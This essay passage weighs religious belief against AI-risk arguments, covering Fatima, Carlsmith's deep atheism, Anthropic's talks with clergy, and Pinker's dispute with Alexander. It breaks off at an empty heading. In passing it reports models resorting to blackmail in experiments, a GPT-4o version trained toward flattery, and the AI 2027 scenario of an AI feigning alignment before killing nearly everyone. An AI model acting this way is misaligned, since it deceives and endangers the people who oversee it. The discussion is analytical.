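In its simplest form, the old argument for God from common consent is that nearly everyone in every age has believed in a god, and the best explanation is that there is one. Most modern philosophers don't take it seriously. Thomas Kelly, a philosopher at Princeton, took it more seriously in a 2011 essay because we rely on agreement as evidence all the time, as when several witnesses say that a car was red. Agreement is stronger evidence the more independently people reached it.

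The formula for discounting agreement among AI-safety researchers also applies to agreement among religious believers. If the correlation between believers' errors is only 0.1, the world's more than four billion Christians and Muslims count as ten independent people, and another four billion would add almost nothing. The true correlation is probably much higher, because most believers learned their religion from their parents and both faiths draw on the Hebrew Bible.

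More distant traditions are more independent of one another, but they agree on less. Theravada Buddhists and ancient Athenians share with Christians, at most, a vague belief that there is more to the world than people ordinarily see. Independent people can also make the same mistake for the same reason. Almost everyone once thought that the sun went round the Earth, because it looks that way from everywhere. If human beings readily see intentions behind storms and illnesses, they would invent gods whether or not any existed, though a believer can answer that God gave them this tendency. Common consent is therefore a fair reply to someone who says that religion isn't worth investigating, but it gives that person little reason to convert.

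### Alex Zhu and the mystics

Some rationalists have argued for religion on LessWrong, and readers have received their posts very differently. *Religion is Good, Actually*, by Gordon Seidoh Worley, has a score of −2 in *Religion*, the forum's index of posts on the subject. *How I started believing religion might actually matter for rationality and moral philosophy*, by Alex Zhu, who posts as zhukeepa, has a score of 129. Zhu came first in the 2012 US Math Olympiad and later wrote a well-received explanation of another researcher's ideas about alignment.

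Zhu thinks that the mystical traditions within the major religions converge on the same truths, and that people can trust them where they converge. He explained his views to Ben Pace, another LessWrong user, over four two-hour conversations. In Pace and Zhukeepa's *Extended Interview with Zhukeepa on Religion*, he agrees with sceptics that most mainstream religion is broken. He compares mainstream religion to science, where he says most published studies fail to replicate and the good scientists know it. At the Parliament of World Religions, he met religious leaders who seemed to him like those scientists. He hopes someone will eventually write a mathematical "Rosetta Stone" to translate between the religions, and he expects it to also solve some of the basic theoretical problems in alignment.

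Pace, who thinks most religions are bad for the world, asked why Zhu needed them at all, since plenty of irreligious people could write down the same hopes for a more just world and Dostoyevsky tells better stories. Zhu's most convincing answers were personal. He is trying to let go of every resentment, and the only other people he finds who care about doing so are religious. Asking what Jesus would do has shown him new ways to resolve conflicts with people close to him, and he now looks forward to calling his parents each week. Zhu could have had these benefits even if the five religions he names agreed about nothing.

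A religious commenter on Zhu's post made roughly this point, saying that rationalists should adopt some of religion's tools, with care, but that Zhu had accepted too many claims at face value on the way to a convenient conclusion. The claim of convergence is the weakest part of Zhu's argument. Zhu says that pluralists, who see their religion as one path among many, are unusual among believers. Anyone who consults mainly pluralists will find a lot of agreement, just as Gebru and Torres found overlap among seven movements they had chosen because they overlapped. Another reader cited a group of contemplatives from many faiths, first brought together by a Catholic priest in the early 1980s, who agreed on seven points about ultimate reality. But the group's members wanted to meet every year, and they worked out the points together.

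A different commenter thought LessWrong should look to religion for insights more often, but distrusted religious advice. Religions that won power and followers outlasted others, so some of their teachings may have survived because they helped leaders, whether or not they helped anyone else. Other teachings may have worked only while leaders could silence critics, or while the world changed slowly. The commenter distinguished the advice to forgive everyone from the claim that forgiving everyone often eases a certain inner conflict. People can check the claim against other things they know, but the advice usually comes without reasons. Zhu agreed that nobody should follow religious advice blindly.

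The Tukanoan women do follow advice blindly, though, and they are right to. Whether to trust such advice depends on who would have suffered if it had been wrong. If its followers would have suffered, and their neighbours could have noticed and done otherwise, the advice has passed a test. The survival of a rule about paying the clergy shows mainly that the rule was good for the clergy. Advice to forgive is harder to judge, because it helps people live together but also benefits those who have wronged others.

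### Zen without the supernatural

Worley tried again in 2025 with *Religion for Rationalists*, which argues that most people, including rationalists, would be better off in an organised religion. He has taken formal vows as a Zen Buddhist, and he meets his group twice a week, chants, bows and makes offerings at altars. He is still an atheist who doesn't believe in anything supernatural, and he says Zen has never required him to. He also suggests Quaker meetings where people mostly sit in silence, and Reform Judaism for people with Jewish ancestry. He is less keen on humanist churches because he thinks they ask too little of their members to do much for them.

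One commenter answered that you will feel pressure to believe false things, even if nobody asks you to, when everyone around you believes them and admires people who do. The commenter was especially suspicious of Worley's remark that religions do something "orthogonal" to truth, and saw it as the first step towards not caring what is true. Worley replied that Zen pulled him towards false beliefs no more than the rest of his life did, including LessWrong. He also banned the commenter from his posts, saying their years of arguments had never done him any good.

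Worley's own experience can't settle this, because a person under slow social pressure may not notice it. It would help to ask people about a belief such as rebirth before they join a Zen group and again five years later.

Researchers have better evidence that a practice can work without its doctrine. Jon Kabat-Zinn, who had studied Zen, designed an eight-week meditation course for hospital patients in 1979 and left out the Buddhist teachings. Elizabeth Hoge and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 276 adults with anxiety disorders to the course or escitalopram, a standard drug, and the two groups improved about equally. The trial had no untreated group, so we can't rule out that some patients would have improved anyway. Still, the result counts a little against Worley's view that a diluted religion does little good, although he was thinking more of meaning and company than of anxiety.

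### How many hours to spend

Nobody has time to study every tradition. A simple rule is to study one when the chance of finding something useful, multiplied by its value, exceeds the value of the time required.

Suppose a benefit would be worth 2,000 hours to you, about a year of full-time work, and a fair look at the tradition takes 30 hours. A 2% chance of finding the benefit gives an expected gain of 40 hours, which justifies the study, but a 1% chance gives only 20. The break-even point is 1.5%, and hardly anyone can tell a 1% chance from a 2% chance in a tradition they know nothing about.

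It is often better to study a tradition in stages. Suppose the chance that it has something for you is only 1%, and that the first three hours, spent with a good introduction and a thoughtful practitioner, are enough to rule out four-fifths of the traditions that have nothing for you and none of those that do. You would then go on to the other 27 hours only about 21% of the time. The average study time would fall from 30 hours to less than nine, which is short enough to make studying worthwhile even at a 1% chance.

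The calculation also changes when people share what they find. Suppose the chance is only 0.1%, but one person's discovery would be worth 2,000 hours to each of 100 people. The expected gain is 200 hours, so somebody should look even if nobody would do it for their own benefit alone. By this standard, a rationalist who has never opened the Upanishads has probably done nothing wrong, but a forum would have made a mistake if none of its members had opened them or if members punished anyone who did. LessWrong's scores for Worley and Zhu suggest that the forum sometimes discourages people who explore such traditions and sometimes rewards them.

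The rule fails if the benefit can be infinite, for the same reason Pascal's wager does. Anyone using the rule should consider only benefits they could recognise when they got them.

### The spinning sun at Fatima

Scott Alexander has spent far more than 30 hours on one Catholic miracle. Three Portuguese children said the Virgin Mary would perform a wonder on 13 October 1917, and about 70,000 people came to Fatima to see it. According to *The Fatima Sun Miracle* (Alexander, 2025), witnesses described a pale sun they could look at without pain. They said it spun, turned the landscape yellow and purple, and seemed to fall towards them. Alexander traced 60 of the roughly 150 surviving accounts to their sources, including one by a reporter for an anti-Catholic newspaper. Only two of the witnesses clearly said they had seen nothing.

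In *fatima and the sample size compensation*, Hanania found the evidence weaker than Alexander did and said the number of witnesses was a key reason it impressed Alexander. The witnesses were not independent, since they stood in one field after months of rumours and heard each other shout. But that doesn't explain what they saw, because even if they all made the same mistake, there must have been something they misinterpreted.

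Some believers argue that the light was a real object in the sky. Alexander estimated that 150,000 people elsewhere in the area should then have been able to see it, but he found only four to six accounts from them. He tentatively proposed an unknown optical illusion that is more likely when thin cloud veils the sun and people expect a marvel. He acknowledged weaknesses in this theory, including that nobody had really observed the illusion in a laboratory and that it hardly explained why some people saw the Virgin's face. The evidence he found most encouraging was a newspaper column by Domingos Pinto Coelho, a Catholic lawyer who had seen the miracle and later saw the same colours and rotation on an ordinary day when clouds half-covered the sun.

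In April 2026 Alexander and his wife went to Medjugorje, a Bosnian village where pilgrims still report a spinning sun. Before the trip they argued about whether seeing it would oblige them to become Catholics. He thought it would. She pointed out that he already had about 500 testimonies, and one more should hardly matter, even his own. At 6:33 one evening she saw the sun turn into a painless, pulsing disc that changed colour. Alexander, standing beside her, saw almost nothing unusual. She had a white spot in the middle of her vision for a few minutes afterwards. (Other pilgrims have damaged their eyes for months by staring at the sun there.)

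*Waiting For The Miracle* (Alexander, 2026) concludes that the Fatima miracle was "basically afterimages and eye damage". In this account, thin cloud makes the sun just dim enough to stare at. An afterimage forms on top of the disc and changes colour, and tiny eye movements spread it into a flickering halo. Longer staring could tint everything a person sees. Alexander admits he has no good explanation for the spinning, and he relied on a language model for the argument that damp air could dim a midday sun enough. The best evidence for his theory came a week or two after the trip, when his wife saw the whole effect again at home in California, before a rainstorm. She was looking for it by then, although no one had promised a miracle.

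In the *Church Times* column *What does an atheist do if they witness a miracle?*, Andrew Brown (2026) calls Alexander "no ordinary atheist debunker". Alexander's investigation did not change the usual atheist verdict, so other rationalists lost little by ignoring Fatima. But the investigation replaced a lazy explanation, mass hallucination, with one that other people can test, and Alexander had to give up his early view that afterimages were too obvious an answer.

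Even an unexplained miracle would have been weak evidence for Catholicism. The similar sun miracles Alexander found include one at a Buddhist temple, and the visionaries at Medjugorje report messages that many Catholics consider heretical. If a spinning sun confirmed the witnesses' beliefs, it would confirm contradictory doctrines.

### Confucian roles and Buddhist selves

Moral claims are harder to check than a report about the sun, but AI researchers have a more pressing use for them. In *AI Alignment, Philosophical Pluralism, and the Relevance of Non-Western Philosophy* (2021), Tan Zhi-Xuan, then a doctoral student at MIT, argued that alignment researchers had taken most of their assumptions from one part of Western philosophy, and compared this to looking for lost keys only under the streetlight. In Tan's view, they tended to treat values as preferences that a machine could infer from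 behaviour, and rationality as satisfying one's preferences as fully as possible.

Tan suggested, among other things, studying Confucian thought about social norms and roles, in which what a person ought to do depends heavily on whether they are acting as a parent, a child, a minister or a friend. Suppose a student asks an AI tutor for the answer to a problem. A system that simply satisfied the student's preference would give the answer, but a good tutor would give a hint. Knowing what tutors are for helps explain why, and the student's preferences may not include that purpose.

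Tan also thought Buddhist philosophy might help with a problem about changing concepts. If an AI that is supposed to protect people learns a better physics, in which there are only particles, it has to work out what counts as a person. In an ancient Buddhist dialogue, a monk tells King Milinda that "chariot" is only a convenient name for wheels, an axle and other parts, and that a person is much the same. Buddhists who accepted this still had to explain why anyone should care about a person's suffering, so they have been working on a similar problem for about two thousand years.

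A critic could say that researchers don't need Confucius to think about roles. The English philosopher F. H. Bradley wrote about the duties of one's station in 1876, and any schoolteacher knows when to give a hint without having read Confucius. In 2024 Tan and three co-authors proposed that AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles and negotiated by the people affected. They could defend that proposal to readers who knew nothing about China. A long tradition can still add detail, such as centuries of argument about what to do when two roles conflict.

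The suspicion about power applies strongly to Confucianism. For centuries, candidates for the Chinese civil service had to master the Confucian classics, and emperors had reason to favour texts that praised loyalty to superiors. A researcher who borrows the Confucian idea of roles should check whether a rule serves the person in the lower role, such as a subject or a wife, or only the person above them.

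Nobody can measure a moral claim as a chemist measures cyanide, but developers could build one assistant that follows users' preferences and another that follows the norms of a role, then ask people from several traditions to judge their conduct without knowing which is which. The study rule favours Tan because alignment researchers have no settled account of human values to fall back on, and a few of them could do the reading for everyone. Yudkowsky's objections to scripture don't undermine Tan's case either, since a Confucian account of tutoring doesn't depend on miracles.

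### Anthropic asks the clergy

When Anthropic wrote Claude's constitution, which describes the values it wants Claude to have, it asked people from different fields and traditions for comments. Those exchanges grew into a larger research project on the moral formation of AI, according to Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026). About 15 religious thinkers met the company in late March 2026, as Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* reports, and a meeting in late April included Jewish, Hindu, Mormon, Sikh and Greek Orthodox participants. Brian Patrick Green, a Catholic ethicist at Santa Clara University who took part, thought the company had realised that its power was growing faster than its "in-house wisdom". He also said some sessions were awkward and people wondered what to do with the advice.

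By May Anthropic had spoken to scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company says it wants to learn how good character forms, without tying Claude to any one tradition. It also describes an experiment that came out of one session, in which participants kept returning to how a mentor or sponsor can act as an outside conscience for someone under pressure to do wrong. Researchers gave Claude a tool it could call during a task for a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude tended to call it just before a consequential action, and often noted its own conflict of interest.

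Anthropic reported "markedly lower" rates of misaligned behaviour on several internal tests but gave no figures, so readers can't tell how large the drop was. The researchers also did not know how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from pausing to reflect. They could find out by comparing the reminder with a tool that returns a blank page. A sudden mention of ethics might also lead the model to suspect a test, in which case the improvement might disappear in ordinary use.

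Even if the tool works, religious doctrine deserves little of the credit. The scholars in that session worked on neuroscience and character formation, and people can see the use of a mentor without believing in God. Religion may have contributed indirectly, since the best-known sponsors are those of Alcoholics Anonymous, which grew out of a Christian fellowship in the 1930s. If so, the tool is another practice that people took from a religion and used without the creed. The experiment gives some support for consulting people who study how character forms, but it can't show that theologians know something about AI that engineers don't.

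Critics call such meetings "ethics washing", meaning that a company borrows the moral seriousness of religion to improve its reputation. Green told the *Washington Post* that some of the Christians who attended wondered at first whether Anthropic, which was in conflict with the Pentagon and with allies of President Trump, wanted political friends (extract published as Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Can AI be a ‘Child of God’?*). He came away thinking that the staff were sincere. He said they had blind spots, and "That's exactly why they want us there."

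Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at Oxford, told Scientific American that it may be better to judge what companies do and the incentives they face than to try to work out whether executives mean what they say. That test is more useful because sincere people can listen carefully and then change nothing. Anthropic could answer the charge by publishing the results of the reminder experiment and a list of the advice it received, with what it did about each item. Véliz also worries that religious language in Silicon Valley gives leaders more power to inspire obedience.

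Chris Olah, the Anthropic co-founder who spoke at the Vatican in May when Pope Leo presented his encyclical on AI, came close to agreeing with her about incentives. Olah was a devout evangelical until he became an atheist at 15, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Who is Chris Olah?*, and his stake in the AI industry has made him a billionaire. He said that people at AI companies will always feel commercial and political pressure, however sincerely they want to do right. He therefore wanted outsiders, including churches, scholars and governments, to watch over the industry, and said it was a mistake to think computer scientists should handle AI by themselves. The clergy who met Anthropic can't provide that oversight as guests, because the company decides whom to invite and which advice to take.

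## Separating the forecasts from their assumptions about mind and God

A person who trusts that a good God sustains the universe may feel calmer about AI than someone who thinks nobody is in charge. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this difference in his January 2024 essay *Deep atheism and AI risk*. He was working for Open Philanthropy at the time and took the danger seriously, so he partly shared the outlook he described. He traces much of the alarm about AI, particularly Yudkowsky's, to a mistrust of nature and of intelligence that goes well beyond disbelief in God.

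If he is right, some people disagree about AI because they disagree about the universe, and arguing about computers won't resolve that. But a forecast can still be justified without the outlook that inspired it. Removing its assumptions one at a time shows whether it is.

### Deep atheism

A "shallow" atheist, in Carlsmith's terms, rejects an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God. A deep atheist also looks for other things that people trust without good reason, and stops trusting them. Yudkowsky collects examples of nature's cruelty, such as old elephants that starve when their last set of teeth falls out. He also cites an experiment in which beetles began eating their own species' larvae, though Carlsmith could not find that result in the paper. After his brother died at 19, Yudkowsky wrote that he never felt a moment of disbelief, because he knew what kind of universe he lived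 in.

Carlsmith contrasts this with Julian of Norwich, the medieval English mystic who wrote that "all shall be well". If a perfect God made everything, then whatever exists is ultimately good, even when nobody can see how. Without God, whether a thing exists and whether it is good are separate questions. Carlsmith compares the situation to shaking a box of sand. If only a sandcastle will satisfy you, you should expect to be disappointed. Yudkowsky is similarly particular about the future, and expects that if human values don't shape it, it will contain almost nothing of worth.

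Carlsmith accepts much of this reasoning but has several doubts about it. Rationalists admire seeing things as they are rather than as one wishes they were. This rules out believing in God for comfort but still allows trust, because someone could look carefully and find that their parents are sane and their civilisation competent. Constant vigilance also has drawbacks, so the mere possibility of danger doesn't justify it. Carlsmith finds Yudkowsky less convincing about other people's competence than about death, and suspects that Yudkowsky's mistrust comes partly from ranking himself above everyone else.

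The sand argument also depends on what a person values. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering should be content with loose sand, since sand doesn't suffer. Evidence can also quickly replace a starting guess. Carlsmith says that most arrangements of atoms aren't cars, but he can point to his car. AI developers have evidence of this kind too. They train their models on human writing and then on human judgements of the models' outputs, so a model's goals are hardly random. The experiments in which models resorted to blackmail suggest that the training doesn't always work.

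Carlsmith's follow-up, *An even deeper atheism*, takes up Robin Hanson's complaint that people worried about AI treat it as alien and want too much control over the values that will shape the future. Carlsmith rejects parts of the complaint but thinks it identifies a real discomfort. A person who trusts nothing may try to control everything, and that can itself be dangerous.

Nielsen (2025), in *Notes on deep atheism*, adds that tragedies and encounters with nature's brutality can change how a person feels about the universe without changing any of their scientific beliefs. He also explores a more hopeful attitude he calls "optimistic cosmism". If these attitudes are largely temperamental, they may explain who finds the warnings believable, but an engineer can't use them to predict what a particular machine will do.

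### Minds on any suitable hardware

Cegłowski's premises for the superintelligence argument, set out in Idle Words, begin with the existence of thinking minds. Most AI forecasters also assume that a suitable computer could have a mind. This assumption combines two claims, that a computer could do everything a brain can do and that it would have experiences while doing it. The first could be true without the second. The philosopher John Searle thought computation alone could never produce understanding, just as a computer simulation of a storm doesn't leave anyone wet.

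Forecasts of AI catastrophe depend only on claims about what AI will be able to do. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) lists three views that many people in AI safety share: AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and those systems will transform the world very soon after. These views concern only what machines will do and how fast, so a person could accept all three and still be certain that machines will never feel anything.

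Machines have already killed people who were struggling to control them. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after faulty sensor readings caused an automatic system to push the nose down repeatedly as the pilots tried to pull up. The software had no experiences and no hostility toward the pilots. It was also very simple, and a superintelligence could respond to its opponents in ways that no autopilot could. It would need a model of the world and a way of choosing actions to do that, but it would not need feelings.

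In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Hollis Robbins (2026) judges a quarrel between Scott Alexander and Steven Pinker in the imagined voice of the novelist Ayn Rand. Robbins's Rand objects that a machine "wants nothing" and that people built it to please. A chess program also wants nothing in Rand's sense, but it will still take an opponent's queen. Because a system that feels nothing can't feel pity, doubts about machine experience are, if anything, a reason for more caution.

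Whether an AI has experiences matters much more to the question of whether people owe it anything. By Robbins's account, Alexander cites a "pain vector" inside a model and compares sceptics to the surgeons who once operated on infants without anaesthetic, while Pinker calls concern for a machine's suffering "depraved". The vector is weak evidence for Alexander's side, because a model trained on millions of human descriptions of pain would probably represent the concept whether or not it felt any. But the sceptic's argument then rests mostly on the model's lack of a body or a nervous system, which people who think minds can run on any hardware won't accept as decisive.

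### Intelligence without goodness

Intelligence can help people learn facts, test arguments and understand their own psychology. Yudkowsky thinks it can't tell them what to want in the first place. Carlsmith traces this view to David Hume, who called reason a slave of the passions. On this view, a brilliant machine could devote itself to making paperclips and never see a reason to stop. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal.

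Some philosophers disagree because they believe in moral truths that hold regardless of what anyone wants, somewhat like mathematical truths. Carlsmith argues that if reason gives people access to those truths, it should give an intelligent AI access too. The paperclip-making AI would then learn through moral reasoning that friendship and beauty matter, and would give up paperclips without any special training. Anyone confident of this could worry much less about alignment.

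But few of these philosophers seem willing to rely on it. Many would say that the AI might know what is right and not care, just as people who agree that they ought to give to charity often don't give. Carlsmith compares such an AI to the demons, who knew God and rebelled anyway. These philosophers disagree with Yudkowsky about what morality is, but they have the same reason to worry about the AI. Others think moral truth lies entirely outside nature and has no effect on anything. If so, it can't restrain an AI, and it is hard to see how humans could have learned it.

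The extinction forecast requires only part of the orthogonality thesis, namely that some very capable AI could have harmful goals and keep them long enough to act on them. Even if such an AI would eventually become morally wise, it could do terrible damage before then.

Yudkowsky and Soares also make a less philosophical argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to a chapter summary in *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, they argue that an AI's goals correspond at best to what its training rewarded, which may differ from what its makers intended. The summary's example is a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o whose training favoured flattery even though the company's specification forbade it. This is the machine "built to please" that Robbins's Rand describes, but its makers had not wanted it to please people in that way. People can see this mismatch between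 training and intention without settling the nature of morality, though a flattering AI is a long way from one that causes extinction.

### Whether a copied mind would be you

Moravec and Kurzweil hope that people will escape death by copying their minds into computers. For this to work, the copy must have experiences, so their hope depends on the stronger version of the assumption about hardware. The copy must also be the same person as the original.

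In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a machine that scans and destroys your body on Earth and builds an exact replica on Mars with all your memories. Many people would call this a way of travelling. Now suppose the scanner doesn't destroy your body but damages your heart, so that you will die within days. You can talk by video to the replica, who remembers your childhood and loves your family. The replica's existence may comfort you, but you are still about to die.

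Copies also create a logical problem. If a replica on Mars is you and a replica on Venus is you, then the two replicas must be the same person. But one can have a toothache while the other doesn't.

Parfit concluded that being the same person matters less than people suppose, and that having someone around with your memories and character is about as good as surviving. Other philosophers think that a person is a living animal, which no computer file could be. Moravec proposed replacing a brain's cells one at a time, so that there would be no moment when the person died. This avoids creating a second person alongside the original, but someone who thinks a person is an animal would say that the procedure still kills the patient, only gradually. When David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed professional philosophers in 2020, about twice as many leaned towards calling uploading death as survival.

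No experiment can decide whether a person survives being uploaded. The uploaded copy would remember going to sleep in the clinic and sincerely report that the procedure had worked, whether or not the original person had survived. A customer who chose the wrong theory of the self would therefore never find out, and later customers couldn't learn of the mistake either.

### Whether more happy lives make a better universe

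Plans to settle the galaxies usually draw on the claim that adding happy people to the universe makes it better, even if nobody who already exists benefits. The best-known version, which philosophers call the total view, ranks outcomes by adding up the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives.

Parfit showed that the total view has an uncomfortable result. Suppose 10 billion people have excellent lives worth 100 units each, for a total of one trillion. Two trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, at one unit each, have a total of two trillion, so on the total view the second population is better. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion, and philosophers have spent four decades looking for a theory that avoids it without implying something just as hard to accept.

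The philosopher Jan Narveson took the opposite position, that morally we should make people happy but have no duty to create more happy people. If he is right, leaving the galaxies empty wrongs nobody, because the people who might have lived there never exist. A supporter of space settlement could still argue that it would protect humanity from disasters on Earth, but a few well-stocked colonies would be enough for that.

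The assumption about experience matters here too, because many futurists expect most settlers to be digital. If computers can't feel, a civilisation of trillions of digital minds would contain no happiness and add nothing to the universe's total wellbeing.

### Removing the assumptions one at a time

The table shows how rejecting each assumption while keeping the others affects four major claims. The verdicts are the author's, and a few depend on how strongly one states the claim.

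| Claim | Minds can run on any suitable hardware | Intelligence and goodness can come apart | A copied mind is the same person | More happy lives make a better universe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause human extinction | Survives if computers merely can't feel; sinks if they can't match human abilities | Mostly sinks, leaving accidents and human misuse | Unaffected | Survives, with lower stakes |
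| People can live for ever as digital copies | Sinks | Unaffected | Sinks as a way to survive | Unaffected |
| Some AIs deserve moral consideration | Sinks for most theories; survives if having goals is enough | Unaffected | Unaffected, though it becomes harder to say what deleting a copy does | Unaffected, though there is less reason to create such AIs |
| Humanity should settle the universe | Weakened, because fragile human bodies would have to make the journey | Unaffected | Unaffected, since the settlers can be new people | Loses its main moral argument |

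Digital immortality is the most fragile of the four claims, because it fails if either of two disputed assumptions is false. The extinction claim depends on only a weak form of one disputed assumption, about morality. Critics who reject the whole futurist outlook because they find uploading absurd have therefore not addressed the warning about extinction.

The table leaves out many non-metaphysical reasons the extinction claim could be wrong. For example, AI progress might stop, alignment might turn out to be easy, or governments might keep dangerous systems switched off.

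### Pope Leo on machines and human limits

Pope Leo XIV signed an encyclical on AI on 15 May 2026, and the Vatican press office published it ten days later. *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) notes that he signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on the condition of industrial workers. By choosing that date, he placed AI among the questions about work and power that popes have addressed since the nineteenth century.

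Leo discusses AI and transhumanism in paragraphs 98 to 120. He denies that AI understands or experiences anything, so he rejects the stronger claim about hardware. Chris Olah spoke at the Vatican about states inside AI models that work like joy and fear. His evidence concerns how those states function, so he and Leo could agree on every measurement and still disagree about what the measurements mean.

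Leo also criticises how transhumanists treat human limits. Transhumanists see ageing and death as faults that engineers should correct. Catholics have traditionally held that body and soul form a single nature, and that people learn patience, humility and care for one another partly by being weak. On that view, uploading would fail because the copy would not be the person, and the attempt would rest on a misunderstanding of what a person is.

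These beliefs rule out digital immortality and moral status for AI. Leo still asks for oversight of AI and, at times, a slower pace. He can do so without attributing a mind to the machines, just as regulators oversee drugs and nuclear reactors without attributing minds to them. He isn't endorsing Yudkowsky's forecast, and Catholics can accept the whole passage while thinking extinction very unlikely. But his requests do undermine Lonsdale's suggestion that fear of AI fills a gap left by lost belief in God, at least as an explanation of why anyone would want to slow AI down.

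### Pinker's secular objections

Disbelief in AI doom doesn't require religion either. Steven Pinker is an atheist who has argued for decades that thinking is a form of computation, so he accepts much of what Yudkowsky assumes about minds. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) describes himself and Alexander as rationalists who agree on almost everything. He accepts that AI has real dangers but calls most of the doom scenarios preposterous, including the one where an AI turns our bodies into paperclips.

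Pinker's long November essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), opens with the grimmer ending of *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote. In that ending, a superintelligent AI pretends to be aligned, helps to cure most diseases and end poverty, and then comes to see people as an obstacle. In mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three. According to Robbins, Pinker dismisses such figures as "moods with decimal points".

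One of Pinker's main arguments, in a passage that Alexander quotes, is that doomers mistakenly treat intelligence as a quantity of power that can rise without limit. He thinks that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

Alexander replies that his argument needs nothing so mysterious. GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, later models will be more intelligent still, and nobody has a good reason to think that progress will stop just below human level. He adds that Pinker has underestimated AI before. In 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models would stop failing at problems such as adding one trophy to two. GPT-4 could do the sum, and an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid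 flow. He also points out that the models that translate best tend to write the best sonnets and forecast politics best, which is hard to explain if intelligence is only a collection of separate tricks.

Alexander has the stronger argument about how capable AI will become. But mathematics depends on experiments less than any other subject, so AI's success there doesn't answer Pinker's point about observation. To design a new virus, an AI would have to find out how real cells respond to it, and those experiments can't go faster than the cells respond. That might give people time to notice, or it might only delay the result.

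Pinker also argues, in Robbins's summary, that an AI would depend on chips and electricity that people supply, which would give it a reason to keep us alive. This is a good argument as long as AI needs people to supply them. Alexander expects people to hand those jobs over to machines, and in *AI 2027* the AI builds factories and solar panels for months before it attacks. Pinker and Alexander disagree about robots, supply chains and human prudence, and anyone can follow the evidence on all three.

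Pinker and Yudkowsky disagree most deeply about motives. *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026), an interview with Pinker, includes the question of whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power. Pinker had answered this in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), where he argued that being smart is different from wanting something, and that people imagine machines bent on conquest because evolution gave our species both intelligence and a taste for dominance. He infers that a clever machine need not want to conquer us. Yudkowsky also thinks that intelligence and goals are separate, but he infers that a clever machine could want anything, and that whatever it wanted, it would find resources useful and people a possible obstacle.

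Both inferences are reasonable but limited. A system with no desire for dominance can still come into conflict with people if taking control of something helps with its task. But a system that pursues limited tasks and stops when it has finished might rarely need to take control. The risk therefore depends on which kind of system companies build, and they have strong commercial reasons to build agents that pursue long, open-ended tasks.

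In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball, another critic, says the AI industry itself imposed the extinction story. This claim is about the story's origin, so it has the same weakness as an argument from religious ancestry. Pinker's objections are more useful because they identify steps in the reasoning that could fail. He shares Yudkowsky's atheism and much of his theory of mind but finds the forecast preposterous. The Pope shares neither but wants AI companies to slow down.

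### Expecting God to prevent extinction

According to *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral* (Torres, 2026), virtually everyone in the West believed for nearly all of its history that humanity was indestructible. Christians had scriptural grounds for thinking so. In Genesis, God promises Noah never again to destroy every living thing. In Matthew's gospel, Jesus says that nobody would survive the last days unless God shortened them, but that God will do so for the sake of the elect. Someone who takes these passages as a guarantee has a reason to doubt any forecast of extinction, whatever the facts about computers.

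Some theologians have reasoned in this way about other dangers. E. Calvin Beisner founded the Cornwall Alliance, an evangelical group whose 2009 declaration on global warming says the Earth is robust and self-correcting because God designed and sustains it. It denies that small changes in the atmosphere could dangerously alter the climate. Beisner could make a similar argument about AI, though it would need some changes because humans, rather than God, design AI systems.

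Others drew the opposite conclusion from nuclear weapons. Geoffrey Fisher, then Archbishop of Canterbury, said in 1958 that for all he knew it was within the providence of God for the human race to destroy itself with them. In the 1980s the Harvard theologian Gordon Kaufman argued that people who expect God to guarantee the outcome will take less responsibility for it, and that the bomb had made this expectation dangerous. The promise to Noah also limits what God will do, without committing him to stop people from doing anything.

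The usual defence of God's goodness supports the same conclusion. Many theologians explain human cruelty by saying that God gave people freedom and allows them to misuse it. A God who respected human freedom during the Holocaust might also respect it while engineers built an unsafe machine. A believer could answer that extinction is different in kind because it would end human history, and that God might tolerate any other horror but not that one. This position is coherent, but humanity's survival so far can't confirm it. Carlsmith also observes that theists insist trust in God doesn't justify passivity. He cites Reinhold Niebuhr, who described human beings as both creatures, who must be humble, and creators, who must resist evil.

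Julian of Norwich is a poor authority for people who expect a rescue. She lived through the Black Death, which killed perhaps half of England's population, and wrote that all would be well without claiming to know how. Her trust was compatible with deaths on a scale that most AI forecasters would call a disaster.

A believer can roughly adjust a forecast for the chance that God would prevent extinction. Suppose the technical arguments alone suggest a 10% risk. Someone who is 90% sure that God exists, and thinks it 50% likely that God would prevent extinction, should reduce that risk by 45%, to 5.5%. For someone 99% sure of both, the risk would still be about 0.2%, or 16 million expected deaths among eight billion people. It falls to zero only for someone completely certain of both, and most theologians think no one can be that certain about what God will permit.

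God might also choose to rescue humanity through people who listen to warnings. In an old joke, a man in a flood turns away two boats and a helicopter because he believes God will save him, and after he drowns, God tells him that they were the help he was waiting for.

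## Measuring how listeners' beliefs affect the reception of AI warnings

Someone who is sure that God would prevent human extinction should logically discount a warning like Coxon's. So far, there is little survey or experimental evidence on whether believers actually do. The closest studies mostly measure something else, such as worry about AI in church or willingness to take a chatbot's advice.

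### Polls about AI and religion

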